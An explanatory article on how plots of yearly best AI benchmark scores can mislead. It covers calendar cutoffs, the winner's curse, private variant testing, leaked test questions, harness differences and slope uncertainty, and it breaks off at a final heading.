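# Reading AI capability trends from each year's best benchmark result

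## What does a plot of each year's best result record?

A plot of yearly best results shows the highest test score that any artificial intelligence (AI) system reached each year. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. On ImageNet, for example, a system has to name what is in a photograph, and its score is the share of photographs it gets right. The best published result on a benchmark at a given date is called the state of the art.

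### What a score is evidence of

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, compiled an early collection of such results. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), which describes the collection, distinguishes problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an important kind of task that a machine might learn, such as understanding a written passage. A metric is a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a test dataset, and a problem may have several metrics or none yet. A measurement is the score that one team's program got on one metric at one time. Every point on a yearly-best plot is a measurement, but people looking at the plot mostly want to know how much progress has been made on the problem.

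A model can score well on a benchmark and still have little practical use. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. One reason is that automatic scoring only works for tasks with a clear statement and a checkable answer, and a lot of real work has neither. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check. Another reason is that companies sometimes tune models to a benchmark in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real use, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

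People disagree about how wide the gap is now. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark results greatly overstate the length of research task an AI system can finish, and that the gap is growing. He bases this on OpenAI's and Google's data about their internal use of AI. He writes as a critic arguing for a position, and he had little data from Anthropic.

A benchmark score is still evidence of a model's broader capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) called even the best benchmarks "narrow glimpses into what AI can do". Yet when they estimated a single capability number for each of about 200 models from around 40 benchmarks, the ranking matched their experience of using the models. That would be hard to explain if each benchmark measured only ability on its own tasks.

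### Building the plot from eight results

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and eight systems have attempted it. All the figures in this table are invented.

| System | Released | Tested | Score | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2019 | April 2019 | 31 | 31 |
| B | November 2019 | December 2019 | 38 | 38 |
| C | June 2020 | July 2020 | 52 | 52 |
| D | February 2021 | March 2021 | 49 | 52 |
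| E | September 2021 | October 2021 | 50 | 52 |
| F | January 2022 | February 2022 | 55 | 55 |
| G | December 2022 | January 2023 | 68 | 68 |
| H | October 2023 | November 2023 | 71 | 71 |

Whoever draws the plot has to choose which systems to include. Without system C, 2020 has no point, and the record stays at 38 until February 2021. Real collections are missing systems too. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it cannot test everything. One edition of its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. When it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models.

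A system has a release date, a date on which somebody tested it, and often a separate date for the paper about it, and these can fall in different years. Google released Gemini 3 Pro late in 2025 and METR added a figure for it in February 2026, so the model belongs to 2025 by release and to 2026 by measurement. The same thing happens to system G in the invented table.

Once the systems and their dates are settled, "the best" can mean two things. The yearly best is the highest score among one year's systems. The record series is the highest score up to each date, including scores from earlier years.

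| Year | Yearly best (by release) | Record at year's end (by release) | Yearly best (by test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2020 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 2021 | 50 | 52 | 50 |
| 2022 | 68 | 68 | 55 |
| 2023 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

The yearly best falls from 52 to 50 in 2021, while the record series stays at 52 because it cannot fall. Both lines are correct, but someone who mistakes the yearly best for a record will think that AI got worse in 2021, even though system C existed and still scored 52. The record series, however, doesn't show systems D and E.

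A plot of each year's best result doesn't show rivals catching up. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place on one widely used index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The record stayed flat during that time, while rival laboratories were closing the gap. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

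The last step is to join the points, usually with straight lines. Between the 2021 and 2022 points of the yearly best (by release), the line climbs 18 points, or a point and a half every month. But the table shows no releases between January and December 2022. The record rose by 3 points in January and by 13 in December. A plot that followed the release dates would look like a staircase, level until a better system comes out and vertical on that day. The data contain no measurements from the months between, though it's reasonable to suppose that developers were making progress then, and a slanted line may be a decent guess at it.

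### Trend, slope, breakpoint and acceleration

A trend line is fitted to all the results at once and, unlike a line joining the points, doesn't have to touch any of them. Its slope is the rise per unit of time. The usual method, least squares, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. From the same eight scores, it gives a slope of 8.2 points a year for the yearly bests by release date and 6.9, about a sixth less, for the yearly bests by test date.

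A breakpoint is a date at which a fitted trend changes slope. To look for one, an analyst fits one line to the results before a date and another to the results after it, then checks whether the two lines fit much better than a single line. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress, measured on a stated scale. Its simplest form is a breakpoint followed by a steeper line. Ho and colleagues used this form in their simulations, but they add that a real acceleration might be gradual, with no single start date.

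### Where such plots come from

Records of this kind are older than the current boom. The Swedish Computer Chess Association kept ratings of chess programs, and the researcher Rodrigo Benenson kept tables of the best results in computer vision. In 2017, Eckersley and Nasser merged these and several other collections into the EFF's collection, entering some figures by hand and using a program to extract others from tables in published papers. They covered image recognition, Atari games, speech and translation, among other areas. They also noted problems with some series. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, changed its questions every year, so its scores were not comparable over time, and they suggested also giving each year's questions to the best earlier entrants. They described gathering the data as a first step toward learning what it implied about the likely effects of AI. The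 project stopped after 2017, and the EFF keeps the page as an archive.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that gathers best results among many other statistics, has introduced such plots to a much wider audience. Its 2023 edition described the year's improvement on many benchmarks as marginal.

Another much-copied picture came from Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who in 2021 introduced Dynabench, a platform for benchmarks that change as models improve. Their figure put many benchmarks on one chart to show how quickly each approached saturation, the state in which the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. Kiela and three co-authors redrew it in 2023 in *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the blog of the company Contextual AI. To fit different tests on one axis they rescaled every score:

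scaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

Here X is the result, H is human performance, and S is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches human performance. If the baseline was 40 and people score 90, a system that scores 80 is plotted at −0.2. On the redrawn chart, GLUE, a set of language tasks, saturated within a year, and SuperGLUE, the replacement meant to last longer, did so even faster. Meanwhile, the 2021 figure had become a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating, including in an article in *Science*.

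Each line in the plot measures something different, as Second Thoughts notes of a similar chart, so readers can't connect the lines into one long trend. Two newer measures are meant to solve this problem.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into a single score for each model. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models that took several of them. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A score of 140 or a slope of some number of points a year therefore means nothing alone, but a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of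 174 in November 2026, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit. METR times skilled professionals on its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person. A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading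 models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### What readers infer

Researchers and Wall Street investors now study METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing down or speeding up, as The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes. They want to know how fast systems are improving, whether the pace has increased, and when systems will reach a given level of capability.

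A long series can give a usable estimate of the speed of progress even when its individual points are imprecise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, but he stood by the long-run slope. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three at one end barely changes the slope, though it would make a comparison between two neighbouring models unreliable.

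Claims that progress is faster than before need more evidence, because they compare two slopes and the recent one usually rests on few results. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was above the earlier trend line, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought it had contributed a lot to the impression of acceleration. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the speed-up was real or a statistical artifact.

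METR made a stronger claim of the same type in November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the finding as a breakpoint around October 2025, where the line on a plot of the company's scores over time becomes about twice as steep. METR said the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

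Predicting when AI will reach a given level requires a slope and an assumption about the shape of the curve beyond the last point. The METR author extended the long-run trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means steady doubling, and got a horizon of one working month in 2030. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group in Berkeley, the horizon grows faster than that. A single parameter sets how much faster, and changing it can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050, but there is little data for choosing its value.

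A reader can misjudge the speed of progress, or whether it is accelerating, even when every score on the plot is correct. If the eight scores in the invented table are grouped by release date, the yearly best rises by 18 points in 2022 and by 3 in 2023, which looks like a sharp slowdown. If the same scores are grouped by test date, it rises by 5 and then by 16, which looks like a surge.

In *Performance Trends in AI*, one of the surveys that went into the EFF's collection, Constantin took the ImageNet results as a sign that progress in image recognition was slowing. She later withdrew that claim because gains in accuracy have to shrink as accuracy nears 100%. She didn't need to correct any of the results.

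## What can raise the best score besides more capable systems?

The best score on a benchmark can rise even when systems have not become more capable. The cause can be luck, a developer testing many versions and publishing one, test questions leaking into training data, a bigger computer, or a change in how testers run the model.

### Luck in a maximum

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, every system has a true score of 50%, meaning an even chance of answering each question correctly. Actual scores scatter around 50 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 points. Five new systems take the test each year, and their errors are independent of one another.

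If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five is expected to be 1.16 standard deviations above the average. The expected gap is 1.54 standard deviations for ten scores, 1.74 for fifteen and 1.87 for twenty.

| End of year | Systems tested so far | Expected record | Expected yearly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 15 | 58.7 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 59.3 | 55.8 |

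Between the first year and the fourth, the record rises by 3.5 points without any progress. It also rises by less each year, so somebody reading the plot would probably mistake this for slowing progress. The expected yearly best stays at 55.8 only while five systems enter each year. If releases became more frequent and 40 systems took the test in one year, that year's expected best would be 60.8.

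The bias doesn't depend on the bell curve. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomized experiments, derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. A lucky run by any entry can raise the maximum, but an unlucky run often barely lowers it, because another entry takes the top place. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The top-scoring entry may not be the best one, so a record tends to overstate its holder's ability by at least as much as it overstates the best system's.

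Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much chance raises the best score on 14 leaderboards. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to resolve a real issue from an open-source software project. It had 173 entries, each a model together with the software around it, and two tied for the lead at 79.2%. The researchers drew 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and ranked all the entries again on that sample. They did this 5,000 times, each time recording how much higher the sample's winner scored on the sample than on the full set. The average excess, scaled to a test of 500 tasks, was 0.9 points. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-place entry came first in 26%.

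The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, and 7 of the 13 were smaller than 0.9 points. The 0.9-point estimate is for the leaders of February 2026, so it doesn't prove that any particular 2025 record was a fluke. But many of those records had margins too small to establish that the new leader was better than the old one.

In a more direct check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the top entry on one half and scored it on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average gap between the two scores was 2.38 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.73. Half a test has about 1.4 times the bias of a whole one, so the gap overstates the bias on the full benchmarks. The bias is largest on short tests. The largest correction, 3.86 points, was for a benchmark with 50 tasks, and halving the bias takes about four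 times as many tasks.

Real errors are correlated, which weakens the effect. The same questions tend to be hard for all systems, so a test that happens to contain many easy questions raises all the scores together without changing the gaps between them. If half of the variance in the invented example were shared by all systems, the expected record after four years would be 56.6 instead of 59.3.

The SWE-bench Verified results suggest that the overlap is large. Xu and colleagues identified a leading group of 13 entries that the data can't rank. If those 13 were equally good and had independent errors, we would expect the highest score among them to be about 3 points too high. Xu and colleagues resampled whole tasks, which preserved the overlap between entries, and estimated an excess of 0.9 points. Part of the difference must arise because the 13 entries aren't equally good.

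### Publishing the best of many private tests

Their correction covers luck in the choice of tasks. It doesn't cover selection that happens before anyone outside the company sees a score.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and identified who had developed the anonymous models. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. The later conference version of the paper mentions a provider that tested 27 variants before releasing one, which ranked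 second on the leaderboard.

To estimate what a developer gains this way, Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200 and picked the highest-scoring one. With 20 variants, the pick scored about 50 points more than a single submission would. The paper's summary gives about 100 points for ten variants, which is inconsistent with this result. They also tested this on the Arena itself by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena.

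LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The simulated gain depends on how widely the variants' scores spread, and LMArena said the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise.

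That's true, but taking the highest score selects for ordinary noise. The intervals for the identical copies were roughly ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard error is nearly 11 points, and the luckiest of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller figure is consistent with scores that have smaller errors, so the two sides may disagree more about how many votes a typical private test collects than about the statistics.

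Fresh votes remove the luck, because nobody used them to choose the model, but they don't remove a real fit between the chosen variant and the tastes of the Arena's voters. Under the policy LMArena published in September 2025, a model that developers tested before release keeps a preliminary score until enough fresh votes arrive. LMArena thinks it's good that the site helps developers find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had responded to an earlier reply from the operators by objecting that vendors could still cherry-pick among dozens of models. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped outsiders judge how good those vendors are at building models. Anyone plotting the results could also have used those scores to see how many attempts lay behind each record, and without that number it's impossible to say how much of the record is due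 to luck.

### Leaked test questions

A model can also score higher because its training data contained the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on that benchmark in February 2026. The record had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

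At least six software engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the automatic checks required a detail that the task description didn't mention. In one task, the checks look for a function with a particular name, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different name.

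A model trained on the original solution can get such a name right. The tasks come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from the description.

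OpenAI doesn't say how many points of the record come from memory, but one of its figures gives a rough estimate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and on at least one of them its written reasoning drew on the software's release notes. Thirty-one tasks out of 500 are 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months. This estimate could be too high, because the model may have solved some of the 31 without having seen them, or too low, because exposure to the solutions may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

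Leakage changes the slope of a trend only if it grows or shrinks over time. If every model had seen the same share of the answers and gained the same number of points from them, all the scores would be too high but the rate of improvement would be right. OpenAI thinks leakage accounts for a growing part of the gains. This is plausible because people keep discussing the tasks online, and newer models can train on those discussions. OpenAI recommended that other developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

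### Hardware, effort and test conditions

The ratings of the best chess programs rose in a roughly straight line for decades, apart from a jump in 2008. The jump coincided with a move to faster hardware, so it shouldn't all be credited to better programming. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) put the long-run gain at about 50 Elo points a year, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Her estimates of hardware's share of the gain were very noisy but consistent with about half.

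In March 2016, just before DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that its gain over earlier programs needed to be adjusted for hardware. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games, and a chart in DeepMind's paper showed it far above its predecessors. The single-machine version on that chart used 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics chips (GPUs), which suit neural networks. Brundage noted that with one GPU it would have been only slightly ahead of the earlier programs Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not ahead of Zen's newest version. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional.

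Brundage wanted to adjust for data and effort too. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of games played on a Go server, and 15 to 20 people had worked on it, while Facebook had one or two people on its own Go program. He proposed tracking several states of the art, such as the best result from a small team with modest hardware and the best result from a large team with a lot of hardware. Comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these two categories. He still called AlphaGo an impressive achievement and didn't think hardware explained all of its success. Even without its search procedure, it did better than all the existing programs that used one.

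Current models' scores depend heavily on the test harness, meaning the software, tools and budget testers use to run a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two record scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's models are designed to work.

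| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Adapter runs cost less at every setting, so spending doesn't explain the gap. More reasoning doesn't either, since Astra scored 34 points higher under the Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than under the Standard harness at maximum effort.

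OpenAI had noticed the problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

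A record series that mixes harnesses can therefore jump when only the harness has changed. After Astra's launch, many people compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison without mentioning this. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, so the gain over Sol is still huge, but it is 55 points instead of 92. ARC Prize now lists both conditions with separate labels. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Brundage had proposed something similar for hardware.

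### When the highest score is the right one

If resources matter this much, well-resourced groups should hold many of the records. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks. It found that research communities were more likely to improve the record if they spanned several institutions, mixed different kinds of organization and kept working on a problem. A European Commission summary of the work, by AI Watch (2021), adds that communities that included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were more likely to succeed.

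These are correlations, and large companies have strong researchers as well as large computers, so we can't tell from the study how much of their success came from money. The researchers also caution against extending the results beyond the benchmarks they chose. They recommend looking at resource use and technical innovation as well as performance, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider the results below the record important too.

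For some questions, though, the maximum is the right measure. Someone who wants to know whether any system can do a task yet, at any price, should look at the system with the most resources in the harness that suits it best. AlphaGo's result needs no adjustment for its hardware, because DeepMind had that hardware and the program played that well on it. Likewise, if one of 27 private variants is truly better than the others, a better model exists, however the developer found it. Luck and leaked answers are still errors, because they raise the score without improving what any system can do on new tasks.

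The faster scores rise, the less this luck matters. On SWE-bench Verified, the record rose by 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Even if the whole 0.9-point bias had appeared during those months, it would explain less than a sixth of the rise. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reports an increase from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Xu and colleagues compared 14 entries on 395 SWE-bench Pro tasks and also put the leader's bias at about 0.9 points, which is tiny compared with a 57-point rise. A bias that stays the same from year to year doesn't affect the slope, because it raises every year's score by the same amount.

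Luck could account for much of a single year's gain in METR's time horizon. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of about 11, while doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by only about 3.3 in a year. However, METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so some of the error is probably shared and doesn't help one model overtake another.

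## How much can one point a year say about speed?

Even if every score were exact, a plot with one point a year would depend on which day the year ends. In Epoch AI's table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with data from 1 September 2026, 18 models set a record between March 2023 and June 2026, counting from GPT-4. To show how much the choice of day matters, the table below gives the record on the same day of each year, for four different days. The scores are Epoch AI's, and the gains are the differences between them.

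| Year ends on | Record at each cut | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December, 2023 to 2025 | 126.2 (GPT-4), 142.7 (o1), 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 16.5, 12.4 |
| 31 March, 2023 to 2026 | 126.2 (GPT-4), 126.5 (Claude 3 Opus), 144.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 0.3, 18.1, 13.9 |
| 30 June, 2023 to 2026 | 126.2 (GPT-4), 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 147.5 (o3-pro), 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 3.8, 17.5, 15.0 |
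| 30 September, 2023 to 2025 | 126.2 (GPT-4), 136.6 (o1-mini), 150.0 (GPT-5) | 10.5, 13.4 |

The apparent speed of progress depends on when the year ends. With a December cutoff, progress appears to slow in 2025. With a June cutoff, it is slow, then much faster, then slightly slower. A September cutoff shows a modest speed-up, and a March cutoff shows no gain followed by the largest gain in the table. All four rows are correct. They differ because the record rises in steps, and moving the cutoff can move a step from one year into the next.

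The slowdown in the December row depends on one release, OpenAI's o1, which came out on 17 December 2024. If it had come out 15 days later, the 2024 point would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the gains would have been 10.5 and 18.4, a speed-up of three quarters instead of a slowdown of a quarter.

The March row is just as fragile, because it depends on the date recorded for one model. The September 2026 table dates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, the last day before the cut, but an older table from Epoch AI dates it to 9 April. With the April date, the gains in the March row become 0.3, 16.2 and 15.9, and the slowdown in the last year nearly disappears.

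These comparisons only work within one edition of the table, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. In the edition that Epoch AI used to study how long models stay in the lead, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so it never holds the record. In the September edition, it scores 162.5 and holds the record. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI has also moved the index to a new statistical method, partly to get better estimates of uncertainty. Adding Claude Fable 5.2's November 2026 score of 174 to the end of the September series would be risky.

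### What a yearly point leaves out

A plot with one point a year can't show when during the year a change happened. In the December row, the record gained 16.5 points during 2024, but it didn't change between 20 June and 12 September. OpenAI then released o1-mini and o1 within about three months, and those two models account for 12.7 of the 16.5 points.

One point a year can also hide pauses. GPT-4 led for 352 days, but the December row includes it only as the first point and doesn't show that the record had stood since March.

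The order of events matters most to people looking for causes. Among the record-holders, o1-mini and o1 were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. To argue that reasoning models made the record rise faster, one has to show that the faster rise came after them. Yearly data can't show this, because the faster rise and the first reasoning models fall into the same interval.

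Plotting every record helps, but it doesn't precisely date a change in speed. When Epoch AI used a series of 17 record-setting models to estimate when progress changed speed, its 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024, which is 17 months and longer than the gap between two yearly points.

How much a yearly point leaves out depends on how often developers release and test new systems. After GPT-4's year at the top, the longest leads that Epoch AI found were 98 days for o1, 96 days for o1-mini and 84 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a median lead of about seven weeks, a typical year has around seven record-holders, and a yearly plot keeps only one. In the September table, this loses nothing in 2023, because GPT-4 is the only record-holder from March onwards, but it drops five of the six records of 2024 and six of the seven of 2025. The pace hasn't slowed since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s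 Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the top spot in November 2026 on a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis.

Many of the dropped records carry little information, though. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader however small its margin, and acknowledges that some of the margins lie within the confidence intervals. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point. GPT-4's 90% interval extends to 130.1, and the first record-holder whose interval lies entirely above that is o1-mini, which came out 18 months after GPT-4. Requiring intervals not to overlap is stricter than a significance test, but it would be wrong to count all 18 records as separate advances.

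### Counting releases or counting days

Plotting every record on its release date avoids the calendar problem, but the fitted line depends on how many products companies release, because least squares gives every point the same weight. Eleven of the 18 records in the September table date from 2025 and 2026, which make up only 44% of the period, so a line through the records mostly follows the recent ones. If a company splits one advance into three small releases, the months around them get three times the weight.

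Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to check whether this mattered. The usual way, which METR also uses, keeps a model only if it beat every earlier model when it came out. This preserves the release dates, but several records set by small margins in quick succession can dominate part of the fit.

Another version uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. It includes strong models that never held the record. It should also reduce the bias toward lucky scores, because it selects models by name instead of by score.

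The other two versions give every day one value, so each year gets the same weight however many models came out in it. The daily maximum is the record on that day, and it still depends on how often developers release models. Suppose the best system they could release improves by a steady 10 points a year, and they release one a year. The public record is then 5 points behind on an average day. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag shrinks to 0.4 points. The record gains an extra 4.6 points during the switch, which looks like a spurt even though only the release schedule has changed.

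Daily interpolation deals with this lag by drawing a straight line from each record to the next, which spreads the gain evenly over the days between releases. But it also smooths out real jumps. For example, it turns the 6.6-point jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini into 84 days of steady progress.

The choice makes a modest difference on the September table. A single least-squares line rises by 13.6 points a year through the 18 releases, 12.4 through the daily maximum up to 9 June 2026, and 12.7 through the interpolated values. The releases give the steepest line because the 352-day wait after GPT-4 is only a gap between two points, while the daily versions have a point for each of those days. This 10% difference is small compared with the differences between the calendar cuts, and Epoch AI found that its main conclusions held in all four versions.

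### How far noise can tilt the line

Real scores contain errors, and with few points those errors can tilt the line a lot. Suppose there are n yearly points, and each one misses the true trend by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The least-squares slope is

slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the year, yᵢ is the score, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. The standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its error, is σ divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². For n consecutive years that sum equals n(n² − 1)/12, so

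standard error = σ √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With three points, the slope is the last score minus the first, divided by two. The middle score has no effect on the slope, which has a standard error of 0.71σ.

| Yearly points | Standard error of slope | 95% margin if σ is estimated from the same points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71σ | ± 9.0σ |
| 4 | 0.45σ | ± 1.9σ |
| 5 | 0.32σ | ± 1.0σ |
| 10 | 0.11σ | ± 0.25σ |

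The last column is much worse for three points because a line can always fit two points exactly. That leaves only one piece of information for estimating how noisy the scores are, and three points can lie close to a line by chance.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals provide an outside estimate of σ. They imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points for o1 and 2.8 for GPT-4, so 2 points is a reasonable value to try. With σ = 2, the December row gives an average speed of 14.4 points a year with a standard error of 1.4, which is precise enough for many purposes.

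The slowdown in the same row is much less certain. It is the second gain minus the first:

155.1 − 2 × 142.7 + 126.2 = −4.1

The difference between the two yearly gains counts the middle score twice, because an error in that score raises one gain and lowers the other. The standard error of this difference is σ√6, or 4.9 points, which is larger than the slowdown. So three yearly scores can give a fair estimate of speed and still be nearly useless for detecting a change in speed. The increase from 3.8 to 17.5 in the June row is about 2.8 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to noise. Epoch AI's fuller analysis also finds an acceleration in that period.

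For N points spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is about σ√(12/N)/T. Doubling the number of points in the same period reduces it by 29%, while doubling the period with the same number of points halves it. Twelve monthly results from a single year give a standard error of 1.0σ, which is larger than the error from three yearly points because the trend changes little relative to the noise in one year. Monthly results over three years would reduce the error to 0.19σ.

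### Why extra records add less than the formula suggests

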